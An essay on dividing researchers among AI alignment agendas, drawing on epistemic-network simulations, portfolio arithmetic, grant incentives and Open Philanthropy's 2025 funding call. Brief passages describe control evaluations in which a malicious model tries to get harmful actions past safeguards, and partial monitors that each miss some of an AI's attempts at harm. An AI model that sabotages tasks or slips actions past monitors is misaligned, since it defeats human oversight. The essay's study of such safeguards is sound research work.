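Kitcher's chemists know how good each method is. In real research, people learn this by working on a method, and they may stop too soon. Zollman's 2007 simulation study, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives an example with four medical researchers. They understand the existing treatment well, and they put the chance that a new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%.

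The two optimists test the new treatment, which really is better, but by bad luck both get mildly discouraging results. All four researchers see both results, and even the most optimistic one's confidence that the new treatment is better drops from 66% to 46%. Nobody tests it again, and further work on the old treatment can't reveal the mistake. With the numbers Zollman uses, this happens 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her confidence would have dropped only to 56%, and she would have run another test.

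He then simulated larger groups in which the new method was always better. Each researcher began with a random belief, used whichever method she thought better, and updated on her own results and those of the colleagues she was connected to. In one network, the researchers formed a circle and saw only their own results and their two neighbours'. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. In a third, the researchers formed a circle around one central person, who exchanged results with all of them. He ran each case 10,000 times.

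The circle settled on the better method most often and the fully connected group least often, but the fully connected group was much faster. Zollman also tested every possible network of three to six people and found that more connected networks were less reliable on average.

The reason is that members of the fully connected group of six had moved closer to each other's opinions, so they gave up on the new method at about the same time. About four times as many of them changed methods after a disappointing round as in the most reliable group of six. When only one person was still using the new method, the fully connected group was almost three times as likely to have nobody using it a round later.

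Something similar happened in research on stomach ulcers. Doctors had suspected since 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and some had treated ulcers successfully with antibiotics. In 1954, the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings were contamination. His study was careful, so each researcher who believed it was behaving sensibly, and most gave up on the idea. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the relevant bacterium poorly. Robin Warren found it in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

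Zollman returned to the model in 2010 with researchers who could hold more varied opinions. According to *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017), he found that giving researchers strong opinions that take a lot of evidence to change is a second way to keep a group from settling too early. The two remedies work badly together, because when researchers are both stubborn and poorly informed, many groups still haven't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

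Kevin Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity. *Theory-choice, transient diversity and the efficiency of scientific inquiry* describes this as a community exploring rival theories in parallel long enough to identify the best one and converge on it.

### Only for hard problems

Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's simulations under many more conditions, with at least 10,000 runs for each. In Zollman's original simulations, the old method succeeded in 50% of trials and the new one in 50.1%. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials a round, so the new method would produce about one extra success on average, while chance typically moves the count by 16, which makes it very hard to learn which method is better.

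The circle's advantage in a group of ten fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded in 51% of trials, and disappeared at 52.5%. This advantage also shrank as groups grew. In a group of 100 facing Zollman's original odds, the circle found the better method in 100% of runs and the fully connected group in 99.1%, but the circle took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the connected group.

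Limiting communication helps only when the methods are nearly equal, the group is small and each round brings little data. Alignment research plausibly meets the last two conditions, since some agendas have a few dozen people and a team may get only a few informative results a year. But a field with a deadline can't wait for a method of avoiding mistakes that takes a hundred times longer.

Rosenstock and colleagues also retested a 2016 model by Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which eight researchers mostly chose the option with the best record but tried the other one with a fixed probability, ε. One option always returned 0, while the other returned 1 on average but varied so much that it often looked worse. The poorly connected group did better when researchers explored in only 5% of rounds, and the well-connected group did better when they explored in 35%. Both differences shrank when the better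 option was easier to recognise.

If a field explores enough, sharing everything is best, but getting people to explore that much is difficult. A researcher who chose her own exploration rate ε would consider what she gives up to run a trial and what she could learn from it, but not what the other seven could learn, so she would usually choose too low a rate.

### Keeping rivals alive without hiding results

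Rosenstock and colleagues prefer two remedies that don't require researchers to stop reading each other's papers. Some researchers can keep investigating an option that looks worse, and the field can require more data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Either would have helped in the ulcer case, where a few doctors did persist. One of them, John Lykoudis in Greece, treated patients with antibiotics from 1958, could not publish his results, and was eventually fined.

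*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by keeping solutions varied for longer. This can happen when people are slow to change their habits, pass information on imperfectly, or talk to only a few others. Some of these count as faults in an individual, so a field might lose some of that variety by training them away.

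Researchers can also vary which agenda they switch to. *Better than Best* found in simulations that groups whose members moved to a randomly chosen option better than their own could outperform groups whose members always moved to the best option they knew of. An alignment researcher leaving her agenda could easily follow the first rule by choosing any agenda she thinks is an improvement, instead of joining everyone else on the current favourite.

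Other philosophers of science have suggested having funders coordinate research topics, requiring companies to share their research, and giving more support to scholars whose work others tend to overlook. The sharing requirement fits alignment particularly well. Outsiders may spend years on a method that a company has privately found to fail, and if a company privately finds that a neglected method works, nobody else can build on that result.

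A small minority of researchers may be enough to let a field reverse a mistake. Lizzeri and colleagues proved that a decision-maker who can give even a little attention to a project she isn't using will use the better one in the long run. A field is in that position as long as a few people keep testing the agenda that most have left.

### What the models leave out

The researchers in Zollman's model eventually get the right answer if they collect enough data, because misleading results occur by chance and independently of each other. In alignment, the benchmark itself may be flawed, and collecting more results on it won't reveal the flaw. The field would then need researchers who use different tests of success, since keeping them on different agendas wouldn't help if they all used the same benchmark.

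The models also fix the list of options at the start, while real researchers invent new agendas and combine old ones. Simulated researchers lose nothing by switching, so the simulations probably exaggerate how quickly groups abandon a method. The models also assume that successes are obvious and that everyone reports results honestly. Rosenstock and colleagues mention a model by Holman and Bruner in which some participants only want to sway the others, and better-connected groups do better in that model.

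Kitcher's assumption that researchers know each method's prospects has also drawn criticism. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg describes an alternative he developed with Ryan Muldoon. Each approach is a point on a landscape, its height represents its payoff, and scientists learn the terrain only by exploring it. This model seems closer to alignment, where researchers disagree about what a given agenda could achieve even if it succeeded.

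The simulations are therefore good evidence that a group of sensible people can abandon a sound idea, but they can't show how many people the alignment field should keep on an unpopular agenda.

### How many bets, and how independent

A field can hedge by supporting several agendas, but this is less effective if the agendas would fail for the same reason. If five agendas each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. If they would all succeed or all fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for one agenda.

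Most sets of agendas are somewhere in between. Suppose all five depend on one assumption, such as that future AI systems will work much like today's, and each still has a 10% chance overall.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each agenda's chance if it is true | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 41% |
| 50% | 20% | 34% |
| 20% | 50% | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

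If Christiano is right that bets on how models generalise are highly correlated, they belong in the lower rows, where adding more agendas of the same kind hardly helps. If the shared assumption has a 20% chance of being true, a sixth agenda that depends on it raises the field's chance of success by 0.3 percentage points. An agenda with only a 5% chance of success raises it by 4 points if it rests on an independent assumption.

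A researcher can be justified in moving to an agenda she thinks is half as likely to work as her own. A funder who ranks agendas by their chance of success and supports the top five may choose five that rely on the same idea.

All of this assumes that one success is enough. If the field needs several, independence becomes a disadvantage.

| Successes needed, out of five | Independent agendas | Agendas that stand or fall together |
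|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 10% |
| Two | 8% | 10% |
| Three | 0.9% | 10% |

One successful agenda would be enough if it produced a complete method for making AI systems pursue what people intend. ARC's most ambitious goal is roughly such a method. But other agendas, such as detecting misaligned models, address only part of the problem.

Where researchers should move depends on whether the field needs only one agenda to succeed or all of them. Suppose one agenda has an 80% chance of success, another has a 10% chance, and a few more people could add ten percentage points to either. If one success is enough, they should join the stronger agenda, which raises the overall chance from 82% to 91%. Joining the weaker one would raise it only to 84%. If the field needs both, they should join the weaker agenda, which raises the overall chance from 8% to 16%, while joining the stronger one would raise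 it only to 9%. Wentworth's complaint that researchers avoid the bottlenecks makes most sense if alignment needs every part to work.

Partial methods can also make up for each other's failures. If five monitoring systems each miss half of an AI's attempts to do harm, and their misses are independent, about 3% of attempts get past all five, compared with half if they all miss the same attempts. Developers who rely on several partial defences therefore need them to fail in different ways even more than they need each one to be good.

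### Covering the space of assumptions

Nobody knows how advanced AI will be designed, so Krakovna (2017) argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* that different teams should work from different assumptions, in the hope that at least some of the assumptions would be right. On her view, an agenda is worthwhile if it helps to cover the range of reasonable assumptions.

She listed several assumptions on which groups differed. One was how similar future systems would be to current ones, which affects whether experiments on today's models are useful. Researchers also disagreed about whether to write down what an AI should value or have it learn this from people, and whether to build one unified system or many parts that check each other. She thought the many-part approach was neglected. She also suggested that work on avoiding side effects should become more abstract, and that work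 on reward hacking, where a system finds unintended ways to get a high score, should become more empirical.

Her main example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She called its research somewhat controversial but valued it because it combined assumptions that no other group was exploring. The institute has since stopped doing technical research, so by her standard the field lost more than just some of its researchers, unless others in agent foundations have started exploring those assumptions.

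Krakovna's argument fits the portfolio arithmetic well, but it depends on what counts as a reasonable assumption. Almost any agenda is unique in some way, so its supporters can always say that it covers something. But being different isn't enough, because in the example above an independent agenda would need at least a 0.4% chance of success to be worth more than a sixth agenda of the usual kind.

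She thought grantmakers could consider a lottery among proposals that pass a quality filter. This would at least stop reviewers' shared tastes from deciding everything, but it would spread money without checking which assumptions the proposals share.

### Spreading too thin

The main objection to covering everything is that each agenda may end up with too few people to succeed. In Kitcher's second kind of curve, an agenda gains little from its first few people, then improves quickly, then levels off. Suppose an agenda with ten people has a 10% chance of success, people beyond ten add nothing, and the field has 20 researchers to divide among independent agendas.

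| Agendas supported | People on each | Each agenda's chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10 | 10% | 19% |
| 4 | 5 | 5% | 19% |
| 10 | 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.3% | 5% |

Spreading 20 people over ten agendas is no better than putting them all on one. A field should pursue fewer agendas than it has good ideas, and properly close some agendas instead of leaving one or two people on each.

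But the first few people on an agenda don't always add so little. A mathematician may make as much progress alone as in a group of five, and the gains from this kind of work probably come early, as they did for Kitcher's chemists in the first example. An agenda that needs to train large models or build shared tools probably needs a team, so applying the same minimum size to both would be a mistake. A field could reasonably support many one-person theoretical projects alongside a few large empirical ones.

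The best division of researchers also depends on how independent the agendas are. If all the agendas in the table succeeded or failed together, the field would do best to pick one and staff it fully.

### Turnover when people leave together

Average turnover doesn't show how much of a field's diversity is at risk. Suppose ten people work on an agenda and each has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. If they decide separately, an average of two leave each year, fewer than five remain in about one year in 150, and all ten leave in about one year in ten million. If they all respond to the same piece of news, average turnover is still 20%, but there is a 20% chance every year that the agenda loses everyone.

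Switching agendas is mostly harmless to the field when researchers do it individually, provided that newcomers replace those who leave and enough experienced people stay to train them. It is much more dangerous when many switch at once, because one misleading result can then end an agenda and leave nobody producing the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Alignment researchers may switch agendas at the same time because they study the same few models, use many of the same benchmarks and read the same posts. Google DeepMind's pivot may be an example of one team's decision spreading, since Shah and Farquhar believe it influenced researchers elsewhere. A researcher who reads advice to switch can't easily tell how many others are acting on it.

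Suppose 50 people work on an agenda and a persuasive post correctly argues that this is ten too many. If each reader considers only whether the argument is sound, all 50 leave. If each instead leaves with a 20% chance, about ten go, and the number will almost always be between four and sixteen. People could get a similar result by leaving in stages and checking how many have already left. A researcher thinking of leaving should ask how many others are staying, as well as whether the agenda looks promising.

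Moving together is sometimes useful, as it was for Kitcher's chemists when the neglected method needed a critical mass of researchers. A team can safely do this when it is a small share of the people working on the agenda it is leaving, but if its members are the only ones, the agenda ends when they leave.

Steering newcomers to different agendas avoids much of the problem. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, stresses training and recruitment because moving established scientists from one method to another is difficult. If a field grows by 20% a year and all the newcomers join other agendas, an agenda with half the field's researchers can shrink to about 42% in a year without anyone leaving it. If the judgement against that agenda turns out to be wrong, the field still has people who know how to do the work.

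## How funders set the rate of switching

Few researchers can stay on a slow agenda or try a risky one without funding, so funders influence turnover whether or not they mean to.

| What the funder decides | How it affects switching |
|---|---|
| Length of the grant | With five years of money, a researcher can sit through several years without results. With six months, she needs something that works in six months. |
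| What counts at renewal | If failure ends the grant, she will avoid risky agendas and leave quiet ones early. |
| Preferred topics | A published list draws many applicants towards the same agendas at the same time. |
| Person or project | A researcher with money for one project can't easily drop it halfway. A researcher with personal funding can. |
| Reserved money | An unfashionable agenda doesn't have to beat the popular ones every year. |

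Insecure funding works like a shorter horizon. Suppose a researcher with a discount factor of 0.9 also has a 30% chance of losing her grant each year, whatever she works on. Her effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the Gittins index of an untried agenda falls from 0.70 to about 0.59. If her familiar agenda works in 60% of years, she should now stay with it, although she should have switched to the new one if her funding were secure.

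### Rewarding the right failures

The chance of losing a grant usually depends on results. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) studies this kind of dependence by putting a bandit problem inside an employment contract. A worker has two years, and in each she can idle, use a familiar method, or try a new one whose chance of success nobody knows. Her employer sees whether she succeeded each year but not which option she chose.

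Suppose the familiar method succeeds in half of all years. The new method is equally likely to be useless or to succeed in 80% of years. The sensible way to explore is to try the new method and go back to the familiar one after a failure.

| Expected successes over two years | Familiar method throughout | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| The funder guarantees both years | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| A failure in the first year ends the grant | 0.75 | 0.72 |

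The threat of losing the grant is enough to make exploring the worse choice, even for a researcher who only wants to produce as many successes as possible.

A funder who wants her to explore has to work out from her results whether she did.

| Results | Chance if she played safe | Chance if she explored |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 25% | 32% |
| Success, then failure | 25% | 8% |
| Failure, then success | 25% | 30% |
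| Failure, then failure | 25% | 30% |

A researcher who sticks with the known method is three times as likely as one who explores to succeed early and then fail. In Manso's best contract for exploration, the funder therefore pays nothing extra for that outcome. He rewards two successes in a row, and he pays more for a failure followed by a success than for the reverse. When the new method is less likely to work, he may have to reward the early failure itself. If the method had only a 30% chance of being good, an explorer would fail in the first year 76% of the time, and would be less likely to succeed twice than someone using the known method.

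Under one-year contracts, a researcher uses the familiar method if the funder rewards success in the first year, and idles if the funder rewards failure. Manso proves that a series of short contracts is as good as a long one for getting people to repeat familiar work, but always worse for getting them to explore. If a new method takes enough extra effort, no series of short contracts will get a researcher to try it.

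In the model, threatening to end a grant stops researchers idling but also pushes them towards low-risk work. When the second effect matters more, a funder does best by promising in advance to keep some researchers it will later want to drop.

In this model, the researcher abandons the new method after one failure, and her funder keeps paying her. This contract speeds up turnover among methods while keeping the same people employed. It also requires quick feedback, because she can't change course until she knows the method has failed.

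Manso describes a case where a promise to tolerate failure didn't work. Bank of America set up a team to test new services in 25 branches and told it to expect 30% of its experiments to fail. Only 10% failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to sell themselves to the rest of the bank, which wouldn't accept them if they failed too often.

Ederer and Manso tested the theory in a laboratory, where people had to find a good location for a lemonade stand. According to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*, 80% of those whose contract did not penalize early failure ended with the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those on pay for performance.

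Alignment funders can copy only part of this. The employer in Manso's model can reward late success because he recognises it when it comes. If nobody can tell for ten years whether a piece of theory was right, a funder can still forgive early failure but has little to reward later, and so can't easily tell whether a researcher is exploring or just idle.

### Biologists on long and short grants

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for money for three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third, knowing that his funding would end if he had no strong data in time. When he applied for renewal four years later, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for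 the work.

Capecchi's case was chosen in hindsight because he succeeded, so it can't show how often reviewers are wrong to discourage such projects. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) looks for systematic evidence by comparing scientists on NIH grants with investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research organisation.

| | NIH project grant | HHMI appointment |
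|---|---|---|
| Usual length | Three years | Five years, usually renewed at least once |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| If the funder doesn't renew | Money stops | Two more years of reduced support |
| Feedback | Limited | Detailed, from leading scientists |
| What the funder chooses | A project with planned deliverables | A person, who may change direction |

HHMI seems to have been as tolerant as it promised. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. How much a scientist had published made no detectable difference to the first decision, but a clear difference to the second. Investigators submitted only their five most notable papers from the period at renewal, although they published 29 on average, so a long list gave no advantage.

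HHMI appoints people who are already doing very well, which makes the effect of an appointment hard to isolate. Azoulay and colleagues therefore compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes in the same areas of biology, chosen by similar juries. They estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier highly cited papers, funding, gender, degree and type of laboratory. They then dropped four investigators too accomplished to match with anyone and 45 prize winners with almost no chance of appointment. Among the remaining 417 scientists, they gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

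By the study's preferred estimate, HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total papers by 39%, papers among the most cited 5% in their year by 55%, and papers among the top 1% by 97%. A simple comparison without matching gives 162% for the top 1%, so much of the raw gap reflects whom HHMI picked. The 97% estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error consistent with anything from about a 23% increase to a threefold one.

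Azoulay and colleagues also report that HHMI investigators had about 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. They treat this as a sign of riskier work, and as hard to explain if HHMI merely picks scientists who would have succeeded anyway. But the investigators published more papers of every kind. In the estimates that use the same matching, total papers rose by about 25% and flops by 31–37%, so the share of papers that flopped rose by less than a tenth. The evidence that the investigators changed direction is stronger. They used newer keywords, journals in a wider range of fields cited them, and their keywords before and after appointment overlapped about 10% less than the prize winners' did.

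The longer, more secure funding seems to have increased movement between topics, which fits Manso's model. Security can make it easier for a researcher to stay with a topic, but also to leave it, so a funder who wants less switching may not get it simply by giving longer grants.

The investigators also took four or five years to pull ahead. For about the first three years after appointment, the two groups' output followed a similar path, so a funder who had reviewed the programme after two years would have seen no benefit.

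Scientists weren't randomly assigned to HHMI or the NIH, and HHMI's judges may have been good at picking scientists who were about to branch out. HHMI also gave its investigators more money, and they didn't publish more papers per dollar than NIH grantees. The program combined long terms, gentle reviews, good feedback and freedom to change projects, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. Azoulay and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for less exceptional scientists, and that the feedback might get worse if HHMI expanded, because it takes a lot of leading scientists' time.

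Biologists can usually recognise an important result within a few years, while alignment researchers disagree about what would count as one. Alignment researchers may also have less time. The HHMI scientists began to pull ahead after four years. If the window for useful alignment work has a 20% chance of closing each year, the chance that it is still open after four years is only 41%.

Alignment funders who want to support slow theory can't rely on yearly reviews, because a year without results is almost no evidence against an agenda expected to produce one every twenty years. At most, a funder might learn whether the researcher is working hard.

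### A list of 21 topics

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) is the clearest statement of what a large alignment funder wants. The foundation now calls itself Coefficient Giving, according to the grants directory Granted AI. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months and said it could spend substantially more if applications were good enough. Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million, and projects would usually last six months to two years.

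That is shorter than an HHMI appointment and closer to the NIH model, but the call also covered looser kinds of support. Applicants could ask for general funding for an existing research organisation, money to found a new one, or a start-up package for a new academic laboratory. A theorist inside such an organisation might get several years without project-by-project review, if the organisation allowed it.

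Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marking eight as favourites and three as having a high bar. Its accompanying guide (Open Philanthropy, 2025) gave eligibility criteria and example projects for each area. For example, a proposal for a "control evaluation" had to describe valuable tasks that a malicious model could sabotage, a team designing safeguards, and an opposing team trying to get a harmful action past them.

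Detailed topics help newcomers, who can start on a well-defined project without first working out which problems matter. They also make proposals easier to compare. But detailed topics can move many people at once. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, $40 million pays for 200 researcher-years, far more than most theoretical agendas receive. Applicants who read the same list will tend to choose the same few agendas, which can leave the others without researchers.

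A funder can also use a list to spread researchers across different methods. In its section on finding the features a network represents, Open Philanthropy asked for work beyond sparse autoencoders and said that, other things equal, it was more likely to fund methods substantially different from existing ones. It didn't want too many people making small changes to a popular technique to improve its scores.

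The foundation said its list wasn't a ranking of importance. It described the topics as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and expected its priorities to change. A researcher who treats the list as expert opinion on which agendas are most promising is reading too much into it.

### Where theory stood in the call

The foundation included theory in several places. One of its eight favourites was analysing a model's internal computation to estimate how often it will do something too rare to find by sampling. This is close to what ARC means by an explanation, and the foundation recommended it to people with strong theoretical backgrounds. A second theoretical area, on why training produces the kinds of networks it does, had neither a star marking it as a favourite nor a warning. Applicants in that area had to avoid assumptions that fail for real networks and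 test their claims by experiment.

Open Philanthropy said it might support research on the nature of agency, the closest it came to agent foundations, as part of its area on conceptual clarity. But it warned that this area had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It wanted applicants with a strong record in philosophically difficult work and preferred proposals with some link to experiments. It also set a high bar for designs for more transparent networks and for entirely new ideas for aligning superintelligence, because earlier ideas for aligning superintelligence had failed to make clear progress. It encouraged anyone with a choice to apply elsewhere.

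Yet the foundation also wrote that techniques for superintelligent systems will probably require fundamental research towards a more principled theory of how AI behaves, and that such research often takes years or decades to become useful. It thought there might still be enough time. So its caution about agent foundations came from a judgement about which theory is making progress, and from doubt about its own ability to judge, rather than from a general dislike of theory or slow work.

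For new ideas about superintelligence, the foundation expected to consider planning grants of three or six months. The recipient would write a fuller proposal, talk to advisers, look for partners and, in rare cases, run a small pilot. Such a grant is a cheap way to find out whether a person can state a problem clearly, but it reveals little about whether the agenda is sound, unless a sound agenda would produce some evidence within six months.

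### Ten weeks, or two years

Training programmes influence the mix of agendas through newcomers, who have the least to lose by joining whichever agenda has a place for them. MATS, one of the largest programmes for alignment researchers, pairs its scholars with established mentors and says it supports a "diverse portfolio" of agendas that might prove useful in different scenarios.

*Why I funded PIBBSS* explains a $25,000 donation that Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, made in 2024. About half of the technical research MATS supports is basic, including interpretability and agent foundations, and half is applied. The programme lasts ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension, and chooses scholars to suit mentors' preferences rather than for the scholars' own research ideas. As a result, Kidd wrote, most scholars are good at running experiments quickly on an existing agenda, and few become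 what MATS calls "Connectors", people who link theory with experiment and sometimes found new agendas. He thought training a Connector ideally takes 12 to 24 months.

A programme can have a diverse portfolio and still reproduce last year's agendas, because each newcomer joins a mentor who already has an agenda. Ten weeks is also too short for a scholar to learn much about a slow agenda, so she will probably judge it by her mentor's enthusiasm.

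PIBBSS, the organisation Kidd was funding, brings academics from outside computer science into AI safety and supports more speculative work. Kidd thought this work had a low chance of succeeding but might be critical if alignment turns out to be very hard, or if there is more time than he expects. He preferred MATS's mix on its own merits, but given what MATS and the AI companies already covered, he concluded that the next dollar should go to speculative research. The same marginal reasoning applied to the last chemist on a crowded method.

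Kidd gave only the minimum the project needed to go ahead, partly so that other donors would have time to consider it. His main reservation was that PIBBSS might be moving towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake even though it could attract more funding, because the field needs a home for "weird ideas". If he was right about the money, large funders' preferences were already affecting an organisation that existed to support other kinds of research.

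### The reply from PIBBSS

People from PIBBSS answered him in the comments. Nora Ammann, who co-founded it and had recently stepped down as its leader, wrote that after two years she hadn't been happy with its concrete research output. She had seen many intriguing theoretical projects come to nothing because no experiments guided them or forced them to make their ideas precise. She still wanted ambitious theory and didn't think a project should be dismissed because it couldn't yet be tested, but she thought its next step should be to find a testable prediction.

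As a remedy, she proposed a modest change in the mix, with about 10–15% of fellows doing empirical machine learning. Above 20%, she would worry about losing what made the programme distinctive. She also thought few other institutions help researchers develop a rough idea into an agenda with enough evidence to be persuasive. Once an agenda reaches that stage, other funders can take over.

Lucas Teixeira, the research director, argued more strongly for quick contact with current systems and against the view that people need long periods of philosophy before they can usefully experiment. Another commenter asked whether PIBBSS would have admitted Darwin, Carnot or Shannon, whose work he thought hardly depended on immediate feedback from the systems of their day. Teixeira thought it would have, and that Carnot and Shannon had probably gained something from the industrial advances around them.

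He also described how PIBBSS selected people for its two schemes. He and his colleagues chose people for the longer-term one, so it followed their tastes and had lower variance. For the summer fellowship, a committee took part and mentors had the final say, and he didn't want his own preference for quick experiments to limit who got in. A funder who wants variety can get some by giving the choice to people who disagree with each other.

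### Was the move away from theory justified?

Kidd wrote, without giving figures, that large funders had been moving from agent foundations and interpretability towards applied work or research useful to governance, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. By 2025, the claim fitted agent foundations better than interpretability. Seven of Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas were about making models more transparent, and one of these, on practical applications of interpretability, was a favourite. The foundation didn't set a share of the money for any area, so the list doesn't show how much theorists received.

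There are good reasons for such a move. Agent foundations has had years of support but has produced few results that changed how anyone trains a model. PIBBSS was set up to favour exploratory work, and its output disappointed its founder. Disappointing tests of sparse autoencoders later led some interpretability researchers to change research direction as well.

But a sound, slow agenda would also show few results for years. If funders cut an agenda because it lacks results, fewer people work on it, it produces fewer results, and the case for cutting it again seems stronger to the next reviewers. Funders need an estimate of how fast a sound agenda with the same number of people should progress, and Open Philanthropy's warning about tractability doesn't include one.

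### When money is plentiful

Open Philanthropy's readiness to spend more than $40 million suggests that it had more money than good proposals. If so, theorists can argue for a lower bar, because a bad grant would waste only money rather than displace a good grant, while a wrong rejection could lose something valuable.

Suppose a two-year theoretical project costs $400,000, and the funder would value success at $20 million. If the money would otherwise go unused, the project is worth funding at any chance of success above 2%. If the money would otherwise go to a project with an expected value of $1.6 million, the chance of success should be at least 8%. A proposal with a 5% chance is therefore worth funding only in the first case.

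A grant uses the applicant's time as well as the funder's money. If the applicant would otherwise do work worth $800,000 on another agenda, the total cost of the grant is $1.2 million, and the threshold rises from 2% to 6%. The 5% proposal now fails even though the funder has money to spare. A grant may also attract other people to the agenda, and if the idea is more appealing than sound, the years they spend on it should be counted too.

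Much depends on what an applicant would do if the funder turned her down. An experienced engineer with a speculative theory probably has good alternatives, but the field loses nothing when a mathematician who would otherwise return to pure mathematics tries alignment research. PIBBSS recruits academics of roughly this kind, so its mistakes do less harm than mistakes that draw people away from existing alignment teams.

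### Proposals that nobody can judge

The main reply to theorists is that a funder can't support good theory without being able to recognise it. Open Philanthropy wrote that it "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals" in all three areas with a high bar. Kidd similarly said he didn't really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and preferred to leave the choice to PIBBSS.

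Suppose 5% of theoretical proposals are good. Reviewers who don't know the area approve half of the good ones and a quarter of the rest, so only about 10% of the projects they fund are good. Reviewers who know the area approve 80% of the good ones and 10% of the rest, so about 30% of the projects they fund from the same pool are good.

A funder in this position should spend less on theory if he thinks it is intractable. If he merely can't assess it, he should first look for someone who can, rather than rely on a high bar. A reviewer who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will apply a high bar to something he can see, such as reputation or clear writing. Unknown researchers with new ideas are then the most likely to miss out on funding.

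One answer is for funders to delegate the choice, as Kidd did when he donated to PIBBSS, but delegates have preferences too. He gave because PIBBSS supported unusual ideas, while its leaders were deciding that they wanted more contact with experiment. They may well have been right, but Kidd couldn't be sure of getting the kind of research he was paying for.

Several independent funders can also support work that one of them would overlook. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals directed applicants to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences, the Foresight Institute and the UK AI Security Institute. Having several funders helps much less if they all consult the same advisers, because they are then likely to overlook the same work.

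Funders can also assess the person, as HHMI does. Open Philanthropy asked applicants with new ideas about superintelligence for a record of progress "in a difficult domain with limited feedback loops", which a mathematician or theoretical physicist could have without any alignment results. Such a record is probably the most practical test for funding theory, though success in mathematics is only weak evidence of judgement about which alignment problems matter.

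Finally, a funder can set aside money for agendas that would lose an open competition, because an agenda whose assumptions are independent of the others' can add more to the field's chances of success than a stronger proposal of the usual kind. A tenth of $40 million would pay for about 20 researcher-years at $200,000 each, enough to support ten people for two years or four people for five. Ten people will cover more ideas, and if results arrive at random, dividing the same researcher-years among more people makes little difference to the chance of getting one. But if a project needs four uninterrupted years, nobody on a two-year grant will finish it unless the grant is renewed.

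The funder should decide in advance what would end the support. The HHMI rule of winding it down over two years would suit theory well, because a researcher who learns that her money stops next month will look for a job. With two more years of reduced support, she could write up what she tried and why it failed, and perhaps find another funder who judges the work differently.
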